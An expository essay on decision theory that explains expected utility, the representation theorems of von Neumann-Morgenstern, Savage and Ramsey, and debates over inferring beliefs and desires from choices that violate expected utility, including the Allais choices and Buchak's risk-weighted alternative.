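# Fixing beliefs and desires when people violate expected utility: a descriptive theory or a different norm of rationality

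## How choices are linked to beliefs and desires, and why the link is disputed

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices depend, or ought to depend, on how likely she thinks things are and how much she wants them. According to its standard version, expected utility theory, she ought to choose the option whose possible results are best on average, with the results she thinks likelier counting for more. Philosophers and social scientists also use the theory to infer what a person believes and wants from what she chooses. That inference requires an assumption about how beliefs and desires lead to choices, usually that people maximize expected utility, at least roughly. Experiments suggest that many people do not. If so, it is unclear what their choices reveal about what they believe and want.

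Suppose someone going for a walk is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the case three possible results: a very comfortable stroll (no umbrella, no rain), a comfortable stroll (umbrella, whatever the weather) and a miserable wet one (no umbrella, rain). Her preference is her ranking of one option against the other. Observers usually infer it from what she chooses, though the two may not be the same. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better, which explains the choice, while many economists take it to be only the choice itself or the disposition to make it. Her credence in rain is how strongly she believes it will rain, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The utility of a result is a number for how strongly she desires it.

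Say her credence in rain is 0.4, and the three strolls have utilities of 10, 7 and 0.

| | No rain (credence 0.6) | Rain (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Taking it comes to 7, so she ought to take it. In general, let S₁ to Sₙ be states of the world of which exactly one obtains, and let Oᵢ be the outcome of option A in state Sᵢ. Then:

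EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₙ)·u(Oₙ)

where p is her credence function and u her utility function.

The same reasoning can run from her choice back to her beliefs and desires. A neighbour sees her leave without the umbrella and assumes that she maximizes expected utility. If he knew her utilities, he could conclude that her credence in rain is at most 0.3, since 10 × (1 − p) must be at least 7. If he knew instead that her credence was 0.4, he could conclude that she minds carrying an umbrella more than the table implies, and that walking with it is worth at most 6 to her. If he knows neither, he can conclude very little, because a single choice constrains credence and utility only jointly. To determine each separately, he needs many choices and some mathematics.

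### What the representation theorems prove

The mathematics is a representation theorem, which is a proof that any preferences meeting certain axioms can be described by a credence function and a utility function under a stated rule. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known early one in 1944. Their theorem concerns a person's preferences among lotteries, and it takes the probability of each prize in a lottery as given.

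Expected utility theory has four axioms about a person's preferences between lotteries. She can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C (transitivity). If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B (continuity). If two lotteries share a component with the same probability in each, that component makes no difference to which of them she prefers (independence). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that her preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

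An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how utilities can be derived from preferences. You prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, and you are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If they have utilities 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must have 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but on both utility scales Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

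In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage went further by doing without given probabilities. His options are acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Breaking a sixth egg into an omelette, for example, yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten, and the cook is not told how likely the egg is to be rotten. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function over states, and a utility function over outcomes (unique except for the choice of zero and unit), such that she prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Roughly, her preferences reveal her beliefs because people prefer to stake a prize on the event they think more likely. Someone who would rather win $50 if a coin lands heads than if it lands tails thinks heads is more probable.

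Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle, which says that a person comparing two acts can ignore any state in which both have the same outcome. A drawback of his theorem is that it requires her to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. These include acts that nobody could perform, such as one that brings a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

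Both theorems are conditional. They don't show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, or that the resulting numbers measure anything in the person's mind. Thoma argues in *Decision Theory* that inferring beliefs and desires from choices requires assuming that choices usually reflect preferences, that people usually obey the axioms, and that the credences and utilities from the theorem match people's actual beliefs and desires.

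### Three uses of one theory

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, a handbook chapter that supplies the central problem here, separates three things people do with this apparatus.

The normative use is to say what someone ought to prefer, given her beliefs and desires or her other preferences. The rule that connects them is a norm, and the dominant one is expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which means taking suitable means to one's ends. The interpretive use is to infer mental states from preferences. Frank Ramsey began it in 1926 with a way to measure degrees of belief by preferences among bets, and Donald Davidson and David Lewis later extended this into a general account of how people make sense of one another. The descriptive use is to model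 and predict what people choose, rational or not. Most theorists who do this have replaced expected utility with a theory that fits people's choices better, such as prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point and weight probabilities non-linearly.

The interpretive and descriptive uses treat predictable lapses differently, though both are about actual people. Suppose our walker leaves her umbrella behind whenever she is in a hurry, even when it looks like rain. A descriptive theorist will include the hurry in the model because it improves the predictions. On Buchak's account, an interpretive theorist will not use these lapses to revise the estimate of how much she minds getting wet. Her other choices show that she minds a good deal, and when she is in a hurry her preferences fail to match what she wants.

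Someone who infers a person's beliefs and desires from their choices need only assume that the person roughly follows expected utility, whereas the normative theory requires every preference to conform to it. If having beliefs and desires required perfect conformity, no one who had them could violate expected utility, and the normative theory could not be used to criticize anyone.

### Mental states or bookkeeping

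Whether any of this is a problem depends on what p and u are. Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that utility was a quantity. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts, they argued that choosing tea over coffee shows that tea has more utility for you, but that no such choice could show it has twice as much. Preferences among gambles later gave the numbers a meaning, but did not settle whether the numbers measure something psychological or merely summarize the preferences.

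Buchak calls the first view psychological realism and the second formalism. Realists take utility to stand for something like strength of desire, and credence for strength of belief, while formalists take utility to be only a compact way to write down a long list of preferences. (Thoma uses "constructivism" for roughly what Buchak calls formalism, whereas Buchak applies the word to any view on which preferences define utility, including functionalism, on which desires are real and partly constituted by their role in preference.) Buchak reports wide agreement that p represents beliefs, so on her account the dispute is mostly about u. But some theorists are formalists about both p and u, and *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes the resulting disagreement as being about whether the pattern of preferences explains why p has the shape it has or the person's credences help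 to explain the preferences.

If someone's preferences break the axioms, no utility function summarizes them in the standard way. A formalist can still point out that the preferences are inconsistent, or look for a different formula that predicts them better. But she cannot sensibly ask how much the person *really* wants the things he is choosing between, because on her view there is nothing to his wanting them beyond his preferences.

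The realist can ask what a person desires even when his preferences are inconsistent, and often has to. Buchak adapts an example from Savage in which a man will add $200 to the price of a new car to get one with a radio, but would not pay $200 to have a radio installed in the same car if it came without one. Anyone can see that these preferences are inconsistent. If his other preferences indicate that he wants $200 more than he wants a radio, the realist can add that declining the radio in the first case would bring his choice into line with his desires, whereas coming to favour paying for it in the second case too would mean changing them. Saying this requires attributing desires to him while his preferences are still inconsistent.

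Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, takes a position that fits neither camp neatly. She sides with the economists in treating the preferences, utilities and probabilities in the models as redescriptions of choice, but she argues that patterns of preference help us infer more ordinary and coarser attitudes, such as a desire to drink some coffee. On this view, we infer mental states after the modelling is done, and the model's p and u are not among them. The problem in the rest of this discussion arises for people who think that p and u are mental states.

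### The Allais choices

The best-known trouble for that view comes from two pairs of gambles that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, gives them with these amounts:

- L₁: $5M with probability 0.1, otherwise $0.
- L₂: $1M with probability 0.11, otherwise $0.
- L₃: $5M with probability 0.1, $1M with probability 0.89, $0 with probability 0.01.
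- L₄: $1M for certain.

People typically prefer L₁ to L₂, and L₄ to L₃. In the first pair, you will probably get nothing whichever you choose, so you may as well try for the larger prize at nearly the same odds. In the second pair, L₄ gives you a million for certain, and a chance at five million doesn't seem worth a 1 in 100 risk of getting nothing.

No utilities for the three amounts allow both preferences to maximize expected utility. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, and the person prefers more money to less, so we can set u($0) = 0 and u($1M) = 1, which leaves only u($5M) unknown.

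Preferring L₁ to L₂ requires 0.1 × u($5M) > 0.11 × 1, so u($5M) must be above 1.1.

Preferring L₄ to L₃ requires 1 > 0.89 × 1 + 0.1 × u($5M). Subtracting 0.89 from both sides gives 0.11 > 0.1 × u($5M), so u($5M) must be below 1.1.

The conflict comes from independence, not from a poor choice of scale or anything odd about very large sums. One can see this by dividing each gamble into the same three slices of probability.

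| | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $5M | $0 |
| L₂ | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L₃ | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L₄ | $1M | $1M | $1M |

Within each pair, the last column is the same for both gambles, so by independence it should not affect the choice. Without that column, L₁ is identical to L₃, and L₂ to L₄. Anyone who chooses L₁ over L₂ should therefore choose L₃ over L₄.

One can avoid the contradiction by denying that the table describes the outcomes correctly. The algebra assumes that $0 has the same utility throughout. If ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million is a different and worse outcome than ending up with nothing in the first pair, then there are four outcomes to assign utilities to, and the contradiction disappears. But a theorist who may redescribe outcomes without limit can make any preferences fit expected utility, and Buchak notes that most philosophers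 therefore want some restriction on the practice.

If the outcomes are the sums of money, an interpreter who saw only the first choice would conclude that this person's desire for $5M exceeds 1.1 on the scale. An interpreter who saw only the second choice, perhaps made the same afternoon, would conclude that it falls short of 1.1. Either choice might be a slip, like the forgotten umbrella. But the pattern is typical and people can give reasons for it, so it is harder to dismiss than a single lapse.

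### Buchak's fork

Buchak traces the expectation that choices reveal beliefs and desires through expected utility to two assumptions. The first is that action aims at the correct norm of rationality. Anyone who acts is trying to take the means to their ends, even if they fail or have never heard of decision theory. The second is that maximizing expected utility is that norm. Together, these assumptions imply that action aims at maximizing expected utility. Isolated failures don't threaten this conclusion, since a person can aim at something and miss.

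Descriptive research might also produce a different kind of evidence, showing that it is seriously misguided to think of people as aiming to maximize expected utility at all. In that case, the two assumptions could not both be true.

On the descriptive route, a theorist keeps expected utility as the norm but extracts people's beliefs and desires with a theory of how they actually behave. She treats those beliefs and desires as the real ones and tells people to maximize expected utility relative to them. Applied to the Allais choices, this would give u($5M) a definite value. Choosing L₄ over L₃ would be a mistake if that value were above 1.1, and choosing L₁ over L₂ would be a mistake if it were below.

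Alternatively, she can keep the first assumption, that action aims at the correct norm, and drop the second, that this norm is expected utility. People may sometimes violate the new norm too, but it must be close enough to what they do that she can use it to infer their beliefs and desires. On this revised-norm route, both Allais choices may be rational for one person with one set of utilities. Buchak proposes risk-weighted expected utility, which adds a function for the agent's attitude to risk alongside credence and utility. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) extends Ramsey's approach to agents who follow this norm.

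Buchak thinks that deciding between the two takes arguments about which norm is correct, not experiments. But she allows that if people diverge wildly from expected utility, their general success in life may be a reason to reexamine the norm.

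## Reading beliefs and desires off choices with expected utility

Both of Buchak's routes depart from the standard way of inferring credences and utilities from choices, which Frank Ramsey set out in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Philosophers at the time were reluctant to use degrees of belief in a theory unless somebody could measure them through behaviour, and Ramsey agreed that degrees of belief needed a measure. He compared them to intervals of time, which also have no precise meaning until we specify how to measure them (quoted in Richard Bradley, *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, 2004).

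A choice depends on both a person's credences and their utilities, so an observer usually can't infer one without knowing something about the other. Ramsey got round this problem by starting with a choice that reveals a credence even to an observer who knows almost nothing about the person's utilities.

### Ramsey's method

The observer starts by looking for an event that the person treats as even odds. He takes a coin and two prizes, b and w, of which she prefers b. He then offers her two gambles. One pays b on heads and w on tails, and the other pays w on heads and b on tails. Suppose she is indifferent between them. If she maximizes expected utility, and p is her credence in heads, then

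p·u(b) + (1 − p)·u(w) = p·u(w) + (1 − p)·u(b)

which rearranges to (2p − 1)·(u(b) − u(w)) = 0. Since b and w differ in utility, p must be 0.5. The observer did not need to know how much better b is than w.

The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* requires that the event be "ethically neutral", meaning that the person does not care for its own sake whether it happens. A coin toss usually qualifies, but a football match does not if she supports one of the teams, because winning a bet on her team brings her both the prize and the victory. Later writers have questioned the notion, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a theorem that does not require it.

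With an even-odds event in hand, the observer can compare differences in utility. Suppose the person is indifferent between a gamble that pays o₁ on heads and o₄ on tails, and one that pays o₂ on heads and o₃ on tails. Each prize has a credence of one half, so the halves cancel:

u(o₁) + u(o₄) = u(o₂) + u(o₃), and therefore u(o₁) − u(o₂) = u(o₃) − u(o₄)

She values the improvement from o₂ to o₁ exactly as much as the improvement from o₄ to o₃. In the simplest case, the observer finds an outcome such that she is indifferent between having it for certain and taking an even-odds gamble between b and w. Its utility is halfway between theirs, so if w has utility 0 and b has utility 1, it has utility 0.5. By repeating the procedure on each half, he can find outcomes with utilities 0.25 and 0.75, and so on as finely as he likes.

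Once he has her utilities he can measure her credence in any event E. He looks for outcomes b, m and w such that she prefers b to w, and is indifferent between having m for certain and a gamble that pays b if E happens and w if it does not. Expected utility then requires u(m) = u(w) + p(E)·(u(b) − u(w)), so

p(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w))

Our walker, whose three strolls are worth 10, 7 and 0 to her, faces a gamble of this form. If she is indifferent one morning between taking the umbrella and leaving it, her credence that it will stay dry is (7 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.7.

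Neth points out that Ramsey gave no recipe for finding a suitable b, m and w. The method also assumes that the person can choose among enough different outcomes that some m always fits. A much larger assumption is that she maximizes expected utility. Ramsey proposed to introduce this "as a law of psychology", though he seems to have had second thoughts. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he dropped the psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it instead as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility.

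### Interpreting a person from scratch

Ramsey's subject has to understand the gambles he offers her. Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how much an interpreter could work out without assuming that he understood the subject's language. Davidson called this task radical interpretation, after W. V. O. Quine's "radical translation".

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) describe an idealized version in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about the world, including how a woman called Karla moves and is disposed to move in any circumstances. At the outset, he knows nothing about what she believes, wants or means. If he could deduce all of that from the physical facts and some general principles of interpretation, the physical facts would settle what people think. Philosophers who use the argument want to reach this conclusion.

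Lewis thought the principles were already implicit in common sense. Everyone knows that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, and he regarded decision theory as "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons", made systematic. His Rationalization Principle is that rational agents act so as to maximize their expected utility given their beliefs and desires. To apply it, an interpreter attributes to Karla whichever preferences fit her behaviour and satisfy the axioms, and then the credences and utilities that make her an expected utility maximizer. Lewis considered the principle close to true by virtue of meaning, because he thought that anyone who doubted that Karla acts on her beliefs and desires in roughly this way would no longer understand what "belief" and "desire" mean.

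Davidson rejected Ramsey's procedure as the interpreter's starting point because someone has to describe the gambles in words the subject understands. He instead used a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a person ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that each is true. Davidson replaced the propositions with uninterpreted sentences of Karla's language. He argued that the interpreter could use her choices between sentences to identify the expression that means "not both", define the other logical connectives in terms of it, and use Jeffrey's mathematics to find out which sentences she holds true. After that, the interpreter would follow what Davidson called the Principle of Charity and assign the rest of her words the meanings that make as many of those sentences true as possible.

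So everything else depends on the decision theory. Lewis also had a principle of charity, which requires Karla's beliefs to be reasonable given her evidence. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson observe that an interpreter cannot apply it until he knows what she takes her evidence to be and what she believed before she had it.

Buchak points out that if the Rationalization Principle is a condition of making sense of someone, then we cannot make sense of people who violate expected utility. This is in tension with how well we understand one another.

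### Bob and the coin

Neth gives a simple case in which the method goes wrong. Alice and Bob both value money linearly, so a dollar is worth ten times as much to each of them as ten cents. Both believe that a coin is fair, and each can buy a gamble that pays a dollar on heads and nothing on tails. Alice will pay up to 50 cents for it. Bob will pay at most 10 cents, and would much rather have 50 cents for certain than the gamble.

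For Alice, Ramsey's formula gives a credence in heads of (0.50 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.5, which is right. For Bob it gives (0.10 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.1, although he is as sure as Alice that the coin is fair.

Ramsey's own first step, the even-odds test, is enough to show the error. Bob thinks the coin is fair, so he does not care whether the dollar is on heads or on tails, and the test puts his credence in heads at 0.5. But he would pay 10 cents for a dollar on heads and the same for a dollar on tails. If these prices measured his credences, he would think heads 10% likely and tails 10% likely, even though the coin must land on one or the other.

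Neth argues that the price a person puts on a bet depends on her attitude to risk as well as her credence. The formula measures a decision weight, the weight an outcome receives in a choice, which can differ from the outcome's probability. Alice's weight for heads equals her credence, but Bob's is far lower.

A defender of expected utility might object that Neth rigged the example by telling us that Bob values money linearly. An interpreter who started with no knowledge of Bob's beliefs or desires would not know this. He would use the coin as his even-odds event, see that Bob is indifferent between 10 cents and an even chance of a dollar, and conclude that 10 cents lies halfway between nothing and a dollar in utility. He would get Bob's credence right but his desires wrong, because he would mistake Bob's caution for a sharply diminishing interest in money.

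That interpretation can fit Bob's choices about one gamble, but not about several. Suppose Bob values any even-odds gamble at the lower prize plus a tenth of the difference between the prizes, as he would if he followed Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. The interpreter sets the utility of $0 at 0 and of $1 at 1, then repeatedly halves the utility interval.

| Even-odds gamble between | Sum Bob finds equally good | Utility the interpreter must give that sum |
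|---|---|---|
| $0 and $1 | 10¢ | 0.5 |
| $0 and 10¢ | 1¢ | 0.25 |
| 10¢ and $1 | 19¢ | 0.75 |
| 1¢ and 19¢ | 2.8¢ | 0.5 |

The interpreter has now given 2.8 cents and 10 cents the same utility, though Bob obviously prefers 10 cents. No utility function for money, however strange, makes Bob an expected utility maximizer. Neth, crediting the economist Matthew Rabin, mentions a further problem with explaining such caution by diminishing interest in money. A utility function curved enough to explain caution over small sums predicts absurdly extreme caution over large ones.

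### The ideal counterpart

An interpreter can keep expected utility by treating violations as lapses, like our walker leaving her umbrella behind when she is in a hurry. In Buchak's procedure, the interpreter takes the person's actual preferences, finds the closest set that obeys the axioms, and derives credences and utilities from that set. These credences and utilities belong to the person's ideal counterpart. On Buchak's account, they also count as the person's own beliefs and desires, because the person aims to satisfy the counterpart's preferences when acting.

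Buchak allows three senses of "closest". It could mean the consistent set that differs least from the person's actual preferences, the one that preserves the values she would endorse when clear-headed, or the one that best fits other facts about her psychology, such as what she says. These probably coincide for the walker but may not for Bob. An interpreter who wants to change as few of Bob's preferences as possible might keep the 10-cent price and adjust his utilities to fit it. If asked to think it over, Bob may decide that a dollar is worth ten dimes to him and raise his price, or he may stand by it. An interpreter who relies on Bob's statement that the coin is fair can rule out a credence of 0.1 but learns nothing about how much Bob wants the money.

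Counting changes does not help with the Allais choices either, since reversing either one restores consistency.

Buchak says that if no consistent set is close, the interpretive theorist will count the person as unintelligible and as not acting intentionally at all. This is hard to accept about Bob if his pattern turns out to be too regular to be explained as lapses, since we can easily understand him as someone who thinks the coin is fair and doesn't like gambling.

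Some people's beliefs really are inconsistent. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. An ideal counterpart has consistent credences by definition, so the interpreter can only conclude that the man has consistent credences too and sometimes fails to act on them. Buchak sees three possible responses. One could insist that he "really" has a coherent set of beliefs, which she finds less plausible. One could derive his beliefs from a privileged group of preferences, such as his bets for small amounts of money. Or, if his preferences divide naturally into some that cluster around one counterpart and some that cluster around another, one could say that he is of two minds.

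A common proposal is to privilege small bets, but Bob's gamble for a dollar is a small bet, and it was the one that led to the wrong answer. The idea that someone is of two minds works better for a person who is confident about her driving at home but anxious about it on the motorway. It doesn't obviously fit someone who has simply failed to notice that his credences add up to more than 1.

### Objections from psychology

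Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, doubt that we can use a representation theorem to find out what anyone believes or wants. They begin with Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences are perfectly consistent. He maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him the credences and utilities he had before the blow, which no longer describe his mind.

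Someone who shares Lewis's view will reply that the case is impossible, because a state that never inclined Holmes to endanger Adler could not be a desire to endanger her. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson accept that this would close the gap if decision theory defines belief and desire. But Meacham and Weisberg doubt that preferences alone could determine either, because beliefs and desires interact with so much else. Many people who know that a cockroach is harmless would rather leave the room than brush it off the desk. An interpreter who looked only at that choice would conclude that they thought it dangerous.

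Meacham and Weisberg's criticism of the approximate view bears more closely on the ideal counterpart. On the approximate view, ordinary people's preferences roughly satisfy the axioms, and the credences and utilities from some nearby consistent set are roughly theirs. Scientists often use such idealized models, but Meacham and Weisberg point out that an idealization is justified only if no other theory at the same level of abstraction describes the facts better. They think several do, including later versions of prospect theory. They also doubt that the approximation teaches us anything. We already knew that, roughly, people stake more on what they believe more strongly. The theory adds that the stake rises in direct proportion to credence, but Meacham and Weisberg take the experiments to show that this is wrong.

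One could retreat to the counterfactual claim that if a person's preferences satisfied the axioms, her credences and utilities would be the ones the theorem gives. Meacham and Weisberg compare this with claims about what we would be like if we were perfect utilitarians. We might have lost our bodily desires, or formed a strong friendship with every sentient being, or changed in some other way, and we have no evidence about which would happen. An inconsistent person could likewise become consistent in many ways, some of which would change her present beliefs. Even if the counterfactual claim were true, it would describe what she would believe and desire if she were consistent, which may differ from what she believes and desires now.

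Buchak's version partly avoids this problem. She doesn't pick the counterpart by predicting how the person would change, and she lets the interpreter use what people say about themselves, which rules out many bad candidates. If Meacham and Weisberg are right that people come nowhere near maximizing expected utility, the interpreter no longer has good reason to rely on this counterpart. Buchak replies that people may come closer to following a different norm, in which case an interpreter can use counterparts that follow that norm.

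### A trilemma for the theorems

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise a different objection, which applies even if Karla's preferences are perfectly consistent. They argue that each available theorem either leaves her beliefs underdetermined, sets conditions that no ordinary person meets, or requires information that the interpreter cannot get from her behaviour.

Jeffrey's theory, which both Lewis and Davidson relied on, makes comparatively modest demands, but it underdetermines Karla's beliefs. Her preferences fix only the product of credence and utility for each proposition. This is true, for example, of X, that it will snow in London in December and she will have a successful career, and of Y, that it will snow in Copenhagen in December and she will have a successful career.

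| | Credence in X | Utility of X | Credence in Y | Utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| Interpretation 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.525 | 1.33 |

The second row comes from multiplying each credence in the first by 1 + u/4, where u is the proposition's original utility, and dividing each utility by the same amount. The products stay at 0.4 and 0.7. If one does this to every proposition Karla considers, with a utility of 0 for a tautology, the new credences still obey the laws of probability and all her preferences stay the same, as long as every original utility is above −4. Yet she thinks X more likely than Y on the first interpretation and less likely on the second. The interpreter could not tell which is right from any choice she could make between propositions. The ambiguity disappears if Karla's desires have no upper or lower limit, but that is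 an odd requirement for having beliefs at all.

Savage's theorem yields a single probability function, but it requires preferences over impossible acts, such as one that brings a wet stroll whatever the weather. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that two acts are enough, each with the same consequence in every state. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even two are too many. If Karla thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, some act must bring her exactly the same consequence whether it does or humanity goes on for another 200,000 years. No interpreter could offer her such an act, and she could not seriously believe that anyone had.

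James Joyce extends Jeffrey's theory with a basic relation of being more confident in one proposition than in another. This relation makes the credences unique, but it is part of what the interpreter was trying to find out. Richard Bradley instead adds preferences about conditionals, such as preferring to learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken rather than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. People plausibly have such preferences, but an interpreter can only offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, and her choice between those meals does not reveal how she ranks the conditionals.

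How much the trilemma matters depends on what the interpreter is allowed to know. It is aimed at an interpreter who has only physical facts, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson stress that they are not criticizing the decision theories for other purposes. A psychologist can ask Karla whether she thinks snow is more likely in London or Copenhagen. For the psychologist, the serious problem is that ordinary people do not come close to satisfying the stronger axioms, because this affects the ideal counterpart as well. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) defends Lewis and attributes several common objections to misunderstandings of how the theory is supposed to work.

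Elliott, in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, also tries to lower the demands. He observes that standard theorems describe "hyperrational angels" who have infinitely precise credences and know every logical truth. His own theorem, which develops Ramsey's, covers people whose credences violate the laws of probability, who are less than certain of things they could work out by reasoning, and who have opinions about only some propositions. They need not maximize expected utility in general. The axioms apply only to their preferences about a limited class of gambles. If a person's preferences about those gambles satisfy the axioms, there is effectively one pair of credence and utility functions with which she maximizes expected utility over those gambles. If she does in fact maximize expected utility there, those are her credences and utilities.

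This partly answers the complaint that the theorems do not apply to ordinary people. It also lets an interpreter attribute inconsistent beliefs, which the ideal counterpart does not, so the man can be described as 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain. But the second step still needs the person to follow expected utility within the privileged class, and Bob does not if that class includes simple bets on a coin. Elliott accepts that a theorem about only some of a person's preferences explains correspondingly little of her behaviour. He also doubts that preferences settle everything about her credences, which depend partly on how she responds to what she sees and works out. In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth (2023) has a similar aim but concentrates on belief. He proves a theorem with weak rationality assumptions that can be used to measure the subjective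 probabilities of partly irrational agents.

### Redescribing the outcomes

The other way to keep expected utility is to redescribe the outcomes, as a theorist can do with the Allais choices. Buchak takes her main example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather go sightseeing in Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because Rome bores him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he will go mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences appear to run in a circle, which violates transitivity, so no utilities fit them.

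Still, Maurice's preferences are easy to understand. He sees staying at home as a quiet weekend if he could have gone to Rome, but as a failure of nerve if he could have gone up a mountain. If the interpreter counts these as two outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular. Buchak concludes that no description of the outcomes is privileged independently of how the agent sees them, so the interpreter has to work out what distinctions Maurice draws as well as what he believes and wants.

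But the interpreter can always draw another distinction. Suppose he labels each of Maurice's options by what Maurice turned down to get it. There are now six outcomes, such as Rome instead of the mountains and Rome instead of home. Each appears in only one of the three choices, so no two choices can conflict. Expected utility also requires Maurice to have preferences between outcomes that he could never be offered together, such as the quiet weekend at home and the cowardly one. Broome calls these non-practical preferences. If the interpreter may assign these preferences freely, he can interpret Maurice as consistent whatever Maurice chooses.

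Expected utility becomes impossible to violate only when the interpreter can both distinguish outcomes as finely as he likes and invent preferences that no choice could reveal. But then his interpretation is not worth much. Leaving out ties, 90 rankings of Maurice's six outcomes agree with all three of his choices, and they give incompatible accounts of what he wants. The interpreter also cannot use Maurice's choices in one situation to predict his choices in a slightly different one, because the outcomes will be different too. Nor can the interpreter still distinguish someone who tries and fails to maximize expected utility from someone who is trying to do something else.

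Meacham and Weisberg make a related complaint, using an example about shopping. Many of us would drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but would not make the same drive to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. We could treat the $10 saving on groceries as a different and more satisfying outcome. But they argue that if utility includes every bias and impulse in this way, it is just whatever remains of a preference once belief has been factored out, and it is hardly surprising that people maximize it.

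Buchak compares rules for limiting redescription from Broome, James Dreier and Philip Pettit. Each gives a condition for counting two outcomes as different.

| Rule | Two outcomes differ if and only if | When it allows Maurice two kinds of staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| Broome | it is rational to prefer one to the other | if it is rational to care about what he turned down |
| Dreier | the agent does prefer one to the other | if he does care about what he turned down |
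| Pettit | they differ in properties that the agent desires or dislikes | if turning it down has a property, such as cowardice, that he cares about |

The rules probably give the same verdict on Maurice, but they can differ on the shopper. Under Broome's rule, the interpreter has to decide whether it is rational to care more about $10 off the groceries than $10 off the computer. If it isn't, the shopper has made a mistake. Under Dreier's rule, she has made no mistake if she really does prefer one saving to the other. Pettit's rule requires that the grocery bargain have some feature she wants, perhaps the feeling of having got a fifth off the bill.

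Both kinds of rule have a drawback. Broome's requires the interpreter to judge which preferences are rational before he has found out what the person wants, and Broome has pointed out that this goes against the spirit of David Hume's view that reason cannot criticize desires. The other two rules do not judge the person's desires, but the interpreter cannot apply them without already knowing a good deal about her psychology, which is what he hoped to infer.

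Redescribing outcomes can still be useful if the interpreter has independent evidence for the new description. Suppose he tries to reconcile Bob's choices with expected utility by saying that losing a coin flip stings, so that ending up with nothing after a lost bet is worse than just having nothing. For Bob to be indifferent between 10 cents and a coin flip for a dollar, we need 0.1 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × x, so losing must have a utility of −0.8. It must feel as bad to him as having 80 cents taken away. If the sting is the same at longer odds, Bob should refuse a free ticket with a one in four chance of a dollar, since 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−0.8) is −0.35. We can test this by offering him the ticket. If Bob takes it and the interpreter responds that losing at longer odds stings less, the interpreter needs evidence for that besides Bob's choice, or he is again fitting a new utility to each gamble.

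### Desires about chances

H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley have proposed a redescription in which people have desires about chances themselves, with no appeal to feelings about losing. Decision theorists usually assume that a half chance of something good is worth exactly half as much as the thing. Stefánsson and Bradley drop this assumption, so a person can value a half chance of a dollar at more or less than half of what the dollar is worth to her. They keep expected utility for cases where she is unsure what the chances are.

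On this view, Bob knows that the coin is fair and wants the dollar as much as Alice does, but he values a 50% chance of getting it at 0.1, while she values it at 0.5. Buchak attributes this difference to their attitudes to risk, which she separates from belief and desire, but this view treats it as a difference in what they desire. The view also fits the Allais choices, because a person may value an increase from a 99% chance of getting a prize to certainty more than an equal increase between two low chances.

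If this is right, an interpreter cannot derive Bob's credence from his price alone. A price of 10 cents would also fit someone who valued chances as Alice does but believed the coin was heavily biased towards tails. Ramsey's even-odds test still works, though, if Bob always prefers a greater chance of a dollar to a smaller one. He is indifferent between winning the dollar on heads and winning it on tails, so he must think the two equally likely.

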